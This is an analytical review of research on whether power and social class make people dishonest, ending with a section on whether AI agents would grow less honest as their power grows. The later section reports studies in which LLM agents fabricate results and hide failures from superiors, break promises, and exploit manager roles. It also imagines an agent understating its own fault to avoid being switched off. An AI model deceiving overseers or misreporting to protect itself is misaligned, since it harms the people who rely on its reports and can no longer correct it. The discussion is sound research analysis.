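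The best-known claim about rich people's honesty comes from *Higher Social Class Predicts Increased Unethical Behavior* (2012), by Piff, Stancato, Keltner and colleagues. They reported seven studies, all with results in the direction the title states.

| What people did | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in front of other cars at a junction | 274 cars | More common among drivers of higher-status cars |
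| Drove on while a pedestrian waited to cross | 152 cars | More common among drivers of higher-status cars |
| Rated how likely they were to act unethically in eight scenarios | 105 students | Higher-class students gave higher ratings |
| Took sweets that would otherwise go to children | 129 students | Students led to feel high in rank took about twice as many |
| Hid from a job applicant that the job would soon end | 108 adults | Higher-class adults were less likely to tell the truth |
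| Overstated a dice score for a chance at a prize | 195 adults | Higher-class adults overstated more |
| Rated how likely they were to misbehave at work | 90 adults | Higher-class adults gave higher ratings, unless everyone had first thought about the benefits of greed |

Only the job applicant and dice studies offered or described a chance to lie. The driving studies measured courtesy on the road and judged class by the make, age and appearance of the car. A driver may have leased or borrowed the car, or bought it by spending less on housing. Only the sweets study assigned rank at random. Students compared themselves with people at either the top or the bottom of society, which changed how well off they felt but gave them no money and no control over anybody.

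In the last study, lower-class participants became about as willing to misbehave as higher-class ones after listing benefits of greed. Piff and colleagues concluded that the classes differ in how favourably they regard greed. If so, the difference in willingness to misbehave lies in attitudes that money and upbringing might together produce even in people with no power over others.

In a 2012 letter, *Evidence that Publication Bias Contaminated Studies Relating Social Class and Unethical Behavior*, Francis objected that seven successes out of seven were implausibly many. He used the test for excess success that he later applied to articles in *Psychological Science*. If each study has a 60% chance of reaching significance, the chance that all seven do is 0.6⁷, or just under 3%. For that chance to reach Francis's threshold of one in ten, each study would need about a 72% chance of success,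 and the samples were too small to give that for effects of the reported size.

Piff and colleagues replied that one can't reliably estimate a study's chance of success from its own result, particularly with only a few studies. This is a fair criticism of the precise figure, but it doesn't make seven successes in seven studies any less surprising. Such a run suggests that some failures went unreported, not that the effect is false.

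*A 4-Study Replication of the Moderating Effects of Greed on Socioeconomic Status and Unethical Behaviour* (Balakrishnan, Palma and colleagues, 2017) repeated the last of the seven studies four times, with mixed results. Thinking about the benefits of greed affected people's answers more consistently than social class did.

In *Social Status and Unethical Behavior* (2023), Jung, Smeets and colleagues repeated both driving studies with preregistered plans and found no effect of status in either. Driving habits differ between places, so the drivers in the original studies may have behaved as reported. But popular accounts treated the behavior of people in expensive cars as evidence about the rich in general, and a pattern that depends on location can't support that conclusion.

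In the largest test, *Social Class and (Un)ethical Behaviour* (2022), Gsottbauer, Müller and colleagues ran two survey experiments with more than 11,000 participants in Germany. They prompted people to think about their own social status, then gave them a task in which they could earn money by behaving unethically. They found no support for the claim that people of higher status behave less ethically, either when they looked at participants' actual social position or when they looked at the effect of the prompt.

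The West Bengal data point the same way, on a much smaller scale. Among the citizens and incoming councillors, members of landowning households reported about one fewer six than members of landless households. The difference could be due to chance, and it shrank to 0.7 sixes when Chaudhuri and colleagues accounted for who was a politician.

### Why wealth is a poor stand-in for power

Even a reliable finding that rich people cheat more, or less, would be hard to translate into a finding about power, partly because money changes the incentives in the tasks researchers use. Five rupees for rolling a six means less to a farmer with several fields than to a labourer with none, so the farmer has a smaller G and may look more honest without having a stronger conscience. A flat fine also hurts him less, which lowers the penalty L, so he may look less honest when parking his car even though his scruples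 are the same.

Piff and colleagues measured social class in several ways, including the appearance of a person's car and people's own sense of where they stood in society. Class is correlated with education, status and upbringing, any of which might affect honesty, so a link between class and honesty may not be due to power. An estimate based on wealth also averages employers and landlords, who have power over others, with rich people on whom nobody depends.

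Power can also come with very little money. The village councillors decide who gets help from the state, but their monthly stipend was about what they could earn in the 90-minute research session. The experienced women's households had about a quarter of an acre of land on average, compared with almost nine-tenths of an acre for the experienced men's. Using land to measure power would have placed these women near the bottom, although they had held public office for at least one term. They reported more sixes than any other group of councillors.

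## How reliable the findings are

The evidence about penalties, such as Fisman and Miguel's parking records, is more reliable than the evidence that power weakens people's commitment to honesty. Much of the evidence for that effect comes from the power recall task. The case for it loses much of its support if the task doesn't change people's sense of power, or if participants behave as they think the researcher expects.

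Research on power relies heavily on priming. *The problem of demand effects in power studies* (Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of 399 experiments in which 54% of the manipulations used it. The paper uses "priming" to mean asking participants to recall, imagine or act out having power, usually without giving them any.

### Does recalling power make people feel powerful?

Imada, Hopthrow and Zibell, in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, tested in three preregistered studies whether feeling powerful makes people care less about their reputation. They used the recall task in the first and third studies. In the second, participants filled in the missing letters of words related to power, to subordination or to neither. The table shows how powerful each group felt afterwards, on a scale from 1 to 7.

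| Study | Method | High power | Neutral | Low power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recall task | 4.50 | 4.52 | 4.64 |
| 2 | Word completion | 4.52 | 4.38 | 4.43 |
| 3 | Longer recall task | 4.77 | 4.37 | 4.21 |

Neither method had a significant effect in the first two studies. In Study 1, the students who had just written about being in someone else's power felt, if anything, the most powerful. Imada and colleagues suspected that these students had rushed, since half of them spent less than about 140 seconds reading the instructions and writing. The questionnaire also seemed to measure how powerful students felt in general rather than at that moment. After the researchers fixed both problems in Study 3, the high-power group felt more powerful than the neutral group (p = .02), but the low-power group still did not feel significantly less powerful (p = .31).

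Khademi and colleagues got a much larger effect in a pretest. People who had recalled having power rated their feeling of power at 5.08 out of 7, compared with 2.97 for people who had recalled lacking it. The wording of the questions may explain much of the difference between the two teams' results. Khademi and colleagues asked people directly how powerful they felt, while Imada and colleagues used less direct statements, such as "If I want to, I get to make the decisions". Someone who has just written about bossing a colleague around can easily guess the expected answer to the direct question. The less direct statements may also be less sensitive to a passing mood.

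None of the three studies found that power changed people's concern for their reputation. This matters for private-report tasks, where powerful people might lie more only because they worry less about looking suspicious. Only Study 3 is a proper test, since the manipulation failed in the other two. In Study 3, the high-power group scored slightly higher on concern for reputation than the neutral group (5.10 against 5.00). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about a quarter of a point lower to almost half a point higher, so a large drop in concern is unlikely.

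Another failed replication concerns approach behaviour, which is central to Keltner's theory. Lammers, Stoker and Stapel distinguished social power, which is influence over others, from personal power, which is freedom from other people's influence. In an experiment with 113 participants, they found that both kinds increased approach behaviour. *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* (2019) repeated the experiment with 295 participants and found neither effect. As in the original, social power led to less stereotyping than personal power, but the difference was much smaller and neither group differed significantly from a neutral one. The failure may not be due to Stapel's fraud, since many honest results also fail to replicate.

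Memory exercises have also failed to affect cheating in research unrelated to power. In a well-known experiment from 2008, people who had tried to recall the Ten Commandments exaggerated their puzzle scores less than people who had tried to recall ten books. Twenty-five laboratories repeated the experiment using a protocol the original researchers had approved. The University of Amsterdam's *Do moral reminders really reduce cheating* (2018) reports no reduction in cheating in the main analysis of 4,647 participants. Like many experiments on power, this one gave people a short memory exercise and then a chance to claim unearned money.

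### Can participants guess what the researcher expects?

Sturm and Antonakis argued that the recall task lets participants guess the purpose of a study. Khademi and colleagues tested this with 1,632 online participants. Half did the high-power or low-power version of the recall task. The other half took part in a lottery in which an allocator divided five tickets among five other people while an observer watched. The allocator's power was real but small, because each ticket gave a one in ten chance of winning a dollar. Allocators could not keep any tickets, so they had no more money than the observers.

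Before the study continued, the researchers also asked half of the participants how powerful they felt. At the end, everyone guessed the purpose of the study, first in their own words and then by choosing from 18 possible relationships, with a small bonus for choosing correctly.

| Source of power | Asked how powerful they felt | Gave a relevant answer in their own words | Identified the hypothesis from the list |
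|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery tickets | No | 0.5% | 7% |
| Lottery tickets | Yes | 5% | 32% |
| Recall task | No | 10% | 33% |
| Recall task | Yes | 12% | 46% |

By the second measure, a single question about feeling powerful revealed the study's purpose about as much as the whole recall task did. Researchers need to ask this question to check whether the recall task worked, but if they ask it before measuring behaviour, more participants will work out what the study is about. Of the people who did the recall task, the quarter who said they had seen such tasks before were also more likely to identify the hypothesis (47%, compared with 37% of the rest).

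These figures probably overstate how many people knew the hypothesis during testing. Participants guessed only after completing three tasks about risk, when it was fairly obvious that risk mattered. Some may have worked out the connection with power only when they saw it on the list.

The study measured risk-taking rather than honesty. Participants first inflated ten digital balloons, earning a point for each pump but losing that balloon's points if it burst. They then rated how willing they were to take risks. Finally, they chose between various sums of money and an even chance of winning $7. One in seven participants received the outcome of one of their choices. Power raised the self-rating by 0.17 points on a seven-point scale (p = .04), but had no significant effect on the balloon task (p = .65) or the choice of gambles (p = .87).

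The study is good evidence that power had little effect on risk-taking with real money, but weak evidence that power changes what people say about themselves more than what they do. In standard deviations, the effect was about 0.10 for the self-rating, 0.02 for the balloons and 0.01 for the gambles. The confidence intervals for the last two both extend to about 0.12, so either effect could be as large as the one estimated for the self-rating.

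Khademi and colleagues also could not show that guessing the hypothesis changed anyone's answers. Power had its smallest effect on the self-rating among people who had handed out tickets and had not been asked how powerful they felt, as a demand effect would predict, but the differences between the versions could easily be due to chance. The researchers still recommend replacing the recall task with choices that have real consequences, because nobody can tell in advance which results a demand effect will distort.

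Real stakes offer much less protection in studies of honesty than in studies of risk. A participant who takes bigger gambles than she likes to please the researcher gives up something she values. But in a dice task, someone who thinks the researcher expects powerful people to cheat can please the researcher by claiming more money, so she profits from going along with the hypothesis. A better safeguard would be to create power in a way that doesn't reveal the topic, as the lottery did.

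### The reply that recall has to be easy

Researchers who use the recall task have an explanation for the failures. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017) argue in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* that the task works only when the memory comes easily. Someone who struggles to remember having power may conclude that he rarely has any, which could leave him feeling no more powerful than before, or even less so.

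In one of their experiments, 100 Americans did the high-power or low-power version of the task, judged the speeding offence from the hypocrisy paper, and then rated how easy the memory had been to retrieve. Power had no significant overall effect (p = .28). Among people who rated retrieval one standard deviation easier than average, the high-power group was more tolerant of speeding than the low-power group (p = .002). Among people who rated it one standard deviation harder than average, the high-power group was less tolerant, but not significantly (p = .101).

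The published coefficients also show which group was responsible. The table below is calculated from them, and zero is the average rating for low-power participants who found recall about as easy as most people did.

| Ease of recall | High power | Low power | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | +0.20 | +0.90 | −0.70 |
| Average | +0.32 | 0 | +0.32 |
| Easy | +0.44 | −0.90 | +1.34 |

Among people who recalled having power, how easily they remembered it made hardly any difference to how they judged speeding. The pattern came almost entirely from the low-power group, where people who more easily remembered being in someone's power condemned speeding more. If the theory is right, the experiment shows that a vivid memory of powerlessness makes people stricter, but it provides little evidence that a vivid memory of power makes them laxer, which is the effect that would support Acton.

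Measuring ease after the outcome creates another problem, because answering the question about speeding may have affected how people remembered the writing task. Lammers and colleagues acknowledge that people who recall power easily may also differ in other ways, such as by holding powerful jobs. They therefore ran another experiment, in which 202 people had to recall either two occasions or eight. They again found that the effect of power depended on ease, but this experiment measured confidence rather than ethics. The two-occasion groups also had 116 people and the eight-occasion groups 86, which would be slightly unusual under random assignment. Perhaps more people gave up when asked for eight memories.

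The paper's other experiments had 97 and 146 participants. Those samples are small for testing whether an effect depends on another factor, which takes many more people than detecting the effect itself.

Imada and colleagues independently tested the idea in their third study by measuring how easy participants found the recall task. Ease did not significantly change the task's effect on how powerful people felt (p = .70). It did change the task's effect on concern about reputation (p = .002), but neither the high-power nor the low-power group differed significantly from the neutral group, whether recall was easy, average or difficult.

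Even if the reply is correct, it explains less than it seems to. In the speeding experiment, people rated the ease of recall at just over 5 out of 7 on average, so the typical participant found it fairly easy, yet the task still had no clear effect. Researchers who want to use ease to explain a failed replication would also need to say beforehand how easy recall must be for the task to work, because otherwise they could explain any failure this way.

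### Power posing

Changing people's posture seemed to avoid the problems of asking them to write about power. In a 2010 study of 42 people, Carney, Cuddy and Yap reported that those who held two expansive poses for a minute each felt more powerful, gambled more, and had more testosterone and less of the stress hormone cortisol.

*The Ergonomics of Dishonesty* (Yap et al., 2013) extended the idea to cheating. Its three experiments found that people in expansive postures were more likely to steal money, cheat on a test and break traffic rules in a driving simulation. Their sense of power appeared to account for the link. This would be striking evidence for weakened commitment, since sitting with one's arms spread doesn't reduce the chance of getting caught.

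The Association for Psychological Science's *Physical Environment May Affect Likelihood of Dishonest Behavior* also reports that, in New York, cars with roomier driver's seats were more often parked illegally. But roomy seats tend to come in large cars, which are harder to fit into a legal space, so the finding's reliability depends on how well the researchers controlled for car size.

Later researchers have tested the 2010 findings many times. Cuddy defends the research and so has an interest in the outcome, but she accepts in *The State of the Science* that some of it has not held up. Four studies failed to reproduce the hormonal effects, and nine experiments failed to reproduce the effect on gambling. She now thinks laboratories measured hormones in saliva too unreliably for anyone to draw conclusions about the hormonal effects either way.

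The evidence for an effect on feelings is stronger. In a combined analysis of six preregistered studies, expansive postures reliably made people feel more powerful. A 2022 meta-analysis of 88 studies with 9,779 participants found effects on both self-reports and behaviour. Cuddy is right that "debunked" is too strong a word for this research as a whole.

But this pattern weakens the claim about cheating. Yap and colleagues proposed that expansive postures make people feel powerful and that this feeling leads them to cheat. If the postures reliably produce the feeling but don't reliably make people gamble more, the feeling alone may have little effect on behaviour. Participants might also report feeling powerful simply because a researcher has told them to adopt a dominant pose. Cuddy's list of later findings covers mood, creativity, pain tolerance and many other outcomes, but not cheating,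 so posture research since 2013 has added little direct evidence about dishonesty.

Cuddy also mentions a meta-analysis of 73 studies in which the effects seemed to come more from contractive postures than from expansive ones. Sitting up straight and sprawling had fairly similar effects, but hunching made a difference. As in the speeding experiment, an apparent effect of having power may be an effect of lacking it.

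### Studies without a neutral group

In *Low power individuals in social power research*, Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018) examined 399 studies from 153 articles published by early 2015 to see how often researchers can tell these two things apart.

| Groups compared | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High power and low power | 257 | 64.4% |
| High power, neutral and low power | 68 | 17.0% |
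| High power and neutral | 71 | 17.8% |
| Low power and neutral | 3 | 0.8% |

Almost two-thirds of the studies therefore could not show whether high or low power was responsible for a difference. When researchers discussed such differences, they still attributed them to high power 52.5% of the time and to low power only 6.2% of the time.

Schaerer and colleagues tested how much low power matters by running the same experiment on two samples of 900 people, registering their plans for the second. Each participant described a subordinate, a peer or a boss. Half then rated how likely they would be to speak first in meetings with that person. The others rated how far they treated the person as a means to their own ends, by agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as "I tend to contact this person when I need something from him/her".

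| Rating from 1 to 7 | Sample | High power | Equal power | Low power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would speak first | 1 | 5.74 | 5.25 | 4.24 |
| Would speak first | 2 | 5.43 | 5.13 | 4.50 |
| Treats the other as a means | 1 | 4.54 | 3.93 | 4.43 |
| Treats the other as a means | 2 | 4.43 | 3.81 | 4.55 |

In both samples, about two-thirds of the gap between high and low power in speaking first came from low power. Subordinates' reluctance to speak up therefore explained more of the gap than boldness among the powerful did. A researcher without the middle group would probably have reported that power emboldens people.

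The second measure is more troubling for research on honesty. People with power over a colleague used that colleague more than equals did, but so did people under a boss's power, to about the same extent. A comparison of high and low power alone would have found no effect. Some null results on cheating, such as the one by Lamprinakos and colleagues, could have the same cause. Their experiment had no neutral group, so it could not have shown whether both groups cheated more than people who hadn't been thinking about power.

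Comparing high power only with a neutral group doesn't solve the problem either. A researcher who did so here would have found that having power makes people treat others as tools, but missed that being subject to power had the same effect. Schaerer and colleagues think this happens because an unequal relationship makes both sides consider what they can get out of it. An earlier conference paper, *Psychological science's preoccupation with the powerful* (Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, 2016), concluded that studies without a low-power group overestimate the effect of high power.

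These experiments have some of the faults that Khademi and colleagues describe. Participants wrote about power and then predicted their own behaviour, and their answers had no consequences. A demand effect is a more natural explanation for the first result than for the second, because most people expect a subordinate to speak less in meetings, but it is less obvious that anyone would expect bosses and subordinates to use each other equally.

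### What pooling can and cannot fix

A 2023 meta-analysis pooled 132 samples from 95 articles on power, status and unethical behaviour. It found that power and status were related to unethical behaviour in opposite directions, which is a good reason to treat them separately.

Many samples don't by themselves make an average trustworthy, because averaging removes only some kinds of error. Suppose each study's estimate is the sum of the true effect, a bias and random noise. The average of k similar studies is then

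true effect + average bias + (noise of about σ/√k),

where σ is the typical noise in one study. With a hundred studies, the noise falls to a tenth of its size in a single study. The bias stays as large as it was. The confidence interval shrinks around the biased figure, so a bigger meta-analysis can be more precise and no more correct.

Publication bias, the tendency for successful results to be published more often than failures, is one source of such errors. Suppose that power has no effect on cheating and that 400 teams each compare 50 powerful people with 50 powerless ones. By chance, about 10 teams will find significantly more cheating among the powerful. If all 10 publish, along with one in ten of the others, 49 results will be published. Their average effect will be about 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.14. With 1,600 teams, the average will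 be the same, but the interval will narrow to between 0.06 and 0.11, making the false effect look more certain.

Cuddy gives two examples of how results can go unpublished. She says an editor had her team drop a second study of felt power in 2010 because it was "just another replication". She also says a large study reproduced three of the four original hormone findings, but someone warned the lead researcher against publishing it. The second story is hard to check, but if it is true, publication bias can start to work against a finding once it falls out of favour.

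One way to look for signs of missing studies is the p-curve, which examines the distribution of significant p-values. Four-fifths of them should fall between .01 and .05 if the effect doesn't exist, but only about a quarter should if it exists and each study has an 80% chance of detecting it.

The main laboratory results on lying and cheating don't look reassuring by this standard. Seven of eight p-values fall between .01 and .05: one from the dice experiment by Lammers and colleagues, two from Lamprinakos and colleagues' tasks, and one from each of Li and colleagues' four studies. Only the p-value for Guinote and Kim's supervisors is below .01. This is a rough count, not a proper p-curve, because some of the results come from the same people and they don't all test the same claim. Real but modest effects in small samples would also produce many p-values in this range. Still, if power had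 a strong effect on honesty, more of them should be much smaller.

Corrections for publication bias use such patterns to estimate what the unpublished studies found, but they can't remove a bias that all the studies share. If the recall task reveals the hypothesis to participants in every experiment, the published and unpublished results will both be too high, and their pattern may look normal. A correction also can't supply a neutral group that the original researchers left out. The same limits apply to Sabey and colleagues' much larger analysis of Keltner's theory.

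Mixing surveys with experiments also makes an average hard to interpret. Surveys of people's real jobs include the effects of self-selection, while experiments that assign power at random don't. In Kim and Guinote's studies, the correlation between power and misconduct, weighted by sample size, was about .11 in the two studies of real jobs and about −.02 in the two that assigned power. Combining all four gives .07, which describes neither the effect of power nor the difference between people who have it and people who don't. A meta-analysis needs to report the two kinds of study separately before its average can be used to judge whether power corrupts.

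One large new experiment would be more useful for measuring power's effect on honesty than another average of the old ones. Researchers would compare all three power groups, hide the study's purpose well, and have participants flip a coin in private for money. If 30% of losers lied in one group and 20% in another, 65% and 60% would claim to have won. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 1,470 people per group, or roughly 4,400 in all. A single laboratory is unlikely to recruit that many, but the 25 laboratories that jointly tested moral reminders analysed data from slightly more people.

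## What carries over to artificial agents whose power grows

An artificial agent should become less honest as it gains power if three premises are true: power makes people less honest, a particular cause produces this effect, and the same cause would be present in the agent. An artificial agent is a computer system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a language model with access to a company's files and payments. It has power over others when it controls something they need, such as a customer's loan or another agent's computing time.

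The human studies leave the first premise uncertain, and psychologists disagree about the second. Whether the third holds depends on why power would make people less honest. Some proposed causes require a human body or a human past, while others could affect anything that responds to incentives. Even if none of the human causes applied, an artificial agent could become dishonest for other reasons.

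### Yudkowsky's case that an AI need not inherit the flaw

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued against the third premise in two blog essays in October 2008. In *Why Does Power Corrupt?*, he proposes that evolution made people corruptible. A prehistoric man who used power to take more wives and more meat for his children would have left more descendants. But nobody would have put him in charge if he had announced that plan, and people are poor at hiding their intentions. Evolution therefore favoured men who sincerely believed that the current leaders were corrupt and that they would do better, but who enjoyed the rewards of power once they had it. This explanation is hard to test, and Yudkowsky notes that hunter-gatherer bands tend to stop anyone from rising far above the rest. He also thinks people can resist the temptation.

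Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, calls the tendency to be corrupted by power "a specific biological adaptation". He argues that people who can't trust their own feeling that they should be in charge should follow a rule against cheating to seize power, even when cheating seems to be for everyone's good. A mind without this tendency wouldn't need the rule for that reason. He thinks the tendency would not appear by itself in a Friendly AI, meaning one designed to be good for people.

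Phil Goetz, a commenter on the essay, asked whether competing AIs might act corruptly simply because it benefited them. Another commenter, Kaj, replied that animals needed built-in tendencies because they couldn't work out useful behaviour for themselves, whereas an AI could adopt a tactic when it helped and then drop it. Goetz answered that the problem is the same whether a corrupt act comes from accumulated mutations or from a millisecond of reasoning, and Kaj agreed that this could happen.

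Yudkowsky and Goetz can both be right because their arguments concern different terms of the earlier formula, in which a person lies when the gain G exceeds the expected penalty dL plus the person's inner aversion to lying, c. Yudkowsky's argument gives a reason to doubt that power would lower an AI's c. Goetz argues that the AI might lie anyway if power changed G or dL.

Stuart Armstrong doubted that power changes people at all. He wrote that a builder who does favours for his friends is a good friend, but a politician who does the same is corrupt. Another commenter objected that the politician is giving away public resources. Armstrong's point still applies to machines, because an agent that rounds up its figures does little harm reporting on a school project but a lot running a pension fund, even if it is equally honest in both jobs.

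Yudkowsky's argument fits today's systems less well than the carefully designed AI he was discussing. When a commenter pointed out that corruptible humans would program that AI, another replied that they probably wouldn't add the flaw on purpose but might add something vaguely similar by accident. Developers train language models on huge amounts of human text rather than writing their dispositions line by line. Much of that text describes powerful people who lie, and a model might learn from it to act like a tyrant.

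### Mood, entitlement and attention

Approach-inhibition theory explains the effects of power partly through mood, and Bendahan and colleagues linked leaders' selfishness to testosterone. A language model has no hormones, and the "rewards" developers use to train it are scores. A program uses these scores to adjust the model so that it repeats whatever scored well. After training, a model gets no such score when someone puts it in charge of a budget.

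A model could still have an internal state that, like a mood, shifts many of its choices at once. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) reports an experiment that altered a model's internal activity to push it towards the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The model's ratings for reporting a colleague's error for personal advantage and for claiming credit for a team's work both rose from 2 to 4. Its ratings for letting a colleague take the blame and for hiding a car's defect from a buyer stayed at 1.

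This suggests that a model can become more exploitative without becoming more deceptive, but the conclusion rests on only two questions about deception. The altered model became more accepting of deception in other cases. Its willingness to let a useful misunderstanding persist rose from 2 to 3.6, and in a separate set of dilemmas it switched to endorsing hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. The experiment also didn't give the model any power, so it can't show whether power would cause such a shift.

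Entitlement could weaken an agent's internal resistance to lying only if the agent had some view of its own importance. One commenter on Yudkowsky's second essay suggested that an AI that protects itself in order to help people may overestimate its own value compared with theirs. An agent that runs a hospital's supplies might, without any vanity, overestimate how much patients would suffer if engineers switched it off, and so describe a serious fault in itself as minor.

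In a later discussion of *Why Does Power Corrupt?*, a reader said rulers can also go wrong by believing yes-men who tell them their ideas are doing good. A manager agent could have the same problem if its subordinates were copies of itself, or if training had made them agreeable.

Powerful people may also pay less attention to others because they depend on them less. An agent with limited time or memory would have a similar reason to stop keeping track of what junior agents want once its results no longer depend on it. Whether this makes the agent less honest depends on why it was honest before. If it told the truth because it considered what a lie would do to the listener, it may stop. An agent that follows a rule against false statements doesn't need to think about the listener, so paying less attention wouldn't remove its reason to be honest.

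### Which models get the power

Leaders may be less honest than other people because dishonest people get power more often. Developers and customers select among artificial agents when they decide which models to keep, copy and put to work. *The Selfish Machine*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises an argument by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. He believes competition among companies and armies already subjects AI systems to natural selection, and that this will make them selfish.

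Selection pressure could make agents more honest or less honest. A customer who catches a bookkeeping agent inventing invoices will probably replace it, but customers can reject only the dishonesty they notice. Suppose 100 agents each fail at a tenth of their tasks, and 20 of them hide half of their failures. If a company keeps the 20 agents with the fewest reported failures, it will keep the 20 that hide some of theirs.

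Agents do hide failures. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models as subordinates working under conditions that hindered their tasks. The agents typically guessed results, replaced sources they couldn't reach or fabricated files, without reporting it. Instructions meant to prevent this helped only a little.

These agents had no subordinates, so an agent doesn't need power over others to be dishonest. Guo and colleagues compare them to employees who lie to superiors to look good or avoid punishment. That behaviour resembles the self-promotional lying that Li and colleagues found among people with less power. But the experiment had no agents in senior roles for comparison, so it can't show whether being a subordinate made deception more likely.

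This kind of selection would not make any agent less honest as its power grew, because the agents that gained power would already have been dishonest. The original argument's conclusion would then be false, but the people who depended on those agents would be no better off.

### Playing the part of a powerful person

Imitation is a much more important cause for language models than for people. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had six models hold conversations in paired roles, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous-chef. Among people, leaders tend to say "we" more and "I" less. GPT-5 did the same, with first-person singular pronouns falling from 1.15% of its words in low-status roles to 0.77% in high-status ones, and first-person plural pronouns rising from 3.15% to 3.71%. Two of the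 other models didn't show this pattern.

With GPT-5, high-status speakers also persuaded their partners more often than low-status speakers did (18.2% against 15.7%). Partners complied with unsafe requests slightly more often when a high-status speaker made them (7.4% against 5.2%). Vijjini and colleagues did not measure whether high-status speakers told the truth. But if partners are more willing to believe high-status speakers, those speakers' lies may be harder to detect, which would lower d.

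A job title gave these agents no control over anything, so the experiment resembles the weakest human studies, in which participants only imagine being a boss. It shows that a model can pick up habits of speech that go with a role. A model could pick up dishonesty the same way, but models don't copy people faithfully. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compares human participants' ratings of motives with ratings from respondents simulated by Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models. If the finding in the title holds for powerful roles, a model that plays a chief executive may behave better than real chief executives.

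Imitation also creates an extreme version of the demand effect. A large model's training data very probably includes Lord Acton's remark and accounts of the hypocrisy experiments. A model told that it is a king may act greedily because kings in stories are greedy, and one told that it is a judge may act fairly. In that case, the label would affect the model's behavior more than the amount of control it has.

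### When only penalties keep an agent honest

Falling penalties can make an agent dishonest even without emotions, evolution or imitation. An agent that is honest only because of the consequences has c = 0, like the promoted colleague in the earlier example, so it lies whenever G > dL. If its operators put it in charge of the agents that check its reports, d falls, and it may start to lie even though it hasn't changed. The penalty could be anything that affects its choices, such as a lower score, retraining or being switched off.

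This argument does not apply to an agent that values honesty for its own sake. Power might still make lying more tempting to such an agent by raising G, the gain from lying, because an agent with a large budget can gain more from a false report than one with a small budget. Only an agent that refuses to lie whatever the gain would stay honest both when the gains grow and when the penalties shrink.

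Some recent experiments change the incentives for lying without changing anyone's power. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models play one-shot games in which each player publicly announced its intended move, then privately chose its actual move, with no penalty for switching. On average, the models departed from the announced move in 56.6% of scenarios.

That suggests a very low c, but the researchers had assigned the models' announcements. A model that breaks a promise someone else chose for it has not clearly lied. Some of the broken promises also helped the whole group, and most models' written reasoning usually showed no awareness of breaking a promise.

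*DecepEval* (2026) tests nine models on 1,532 cases from 28 professional scenarios. Each case has a neutral version and a version that adds pressure, incentive, opportunity or conflict. These additions increased deception even among models that rarely deceived in the neutral versions. An incentive raises G, and an opportunity may lower d. Power over others often brings both incentive and opportunity, though it is not one of the four conditions tested.

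### Managers, kings and officials

Researchers have also put language models in charge of other agents. In an early example, *I Want to Break Free!* (2024) has one model play a prison guard and another play a prisoner. Some versions of the prompt tell the guard to be merciless, some tell it to be humane, and one prescribes no personality. Only the last could show the effect of the role itself, because a guard that humiliates a prisoner after being told to be merciless is following instructions.

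*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a manager had real control over other agents' earnings. Five agents each received 20 tokens per round and could pay any number of them into a shared pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each agent did best by paying nothing while the others paid in. The manager saw every contribution and could fine or reward individual agents. Every five rounds, the agents voted on who should be manager.

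The agents could announce how much they planned to contribute, and the researchers counted a clear gap between the announced and actual amounts as deception. The table shows how often deception occurred when everyone could see the manager's punishments and when punishments were anonymous.

| Model | Visible punishments | Anonymous punishments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 2.4% |
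| Grok 3 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| Qwen Plus | 21.4% | 21.7% |

Seyedin and colleagues conclude that the models' honesty is "more like a strategic equilibrium than a fixed trait", but the evidence for this is thin. Each condition had five games of 20 rounds, so five agents could send at most 500 public messages, and a rate of 2% means ten broken promises or fewer. Seyedin and colleagues advise caution about differences of a few percentage points. The prompt also told agents to maximise their own earnings, so it is harder to know how honest they would be without that instruction.

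Anonymity doesn't quite support the conclusion either, because the manager still saw every contribution and could impose the same fines, so a worker who broke a promise was as easy to catch as before. The workers could no longer see who had punished them or why, which made the threat of punishment less obvious but mainly freed the manager from justifying its decisions. The published rates combine managers and workers, so they can't show whether the agents with power lied more.

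The private deals bear more directly on this question. Candidates for manager offered rewards in exchange for votes. Among the deals researchers could trace to the end, voters broke 39%, managers broke 33%, and both sides kept 18%. Assuming a manager could break a deal only after the voter had kept it, managers broke about two-thirds of the deals that depended on them (33 of 51). By then the manager already had the vote, and the promised reward would have cost it tokens. An agent with c close to zero would break such a promise without having become less honest in office.

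Managers also faced little threat of losing office. When all five agents were the same model, the first elected manager won every later election. In mixed groups, the sitting manager lost only 4 of 48 elections.

Grok behaved like an agent that cooperates because of penalties. It contributed something in only 16% of its turns without a manager, but in every turn when a manager could punish it. It was selfish but not especially deceptive, with a deception rate of only 0.9% across all the experiments.

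*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) comes closest to varying only the agents' power. Four agents, all the same model, took money from a shared pool that started at $120. Whatever they left doubled before the next round, up to $120, and the pool collapsed if too little remained. When the agents were equals, each could take up to $30 per round. A boss had the same limit but chose last, after seeing what the others had taken. A king also chose last and could take everything that was left. In a final version, the king first told the others how much the pool contained, and could lie about it.

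The table gives the percentage of games in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds. Borah ran each version five times, so each game accounts for 20 percentage points.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who announces the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
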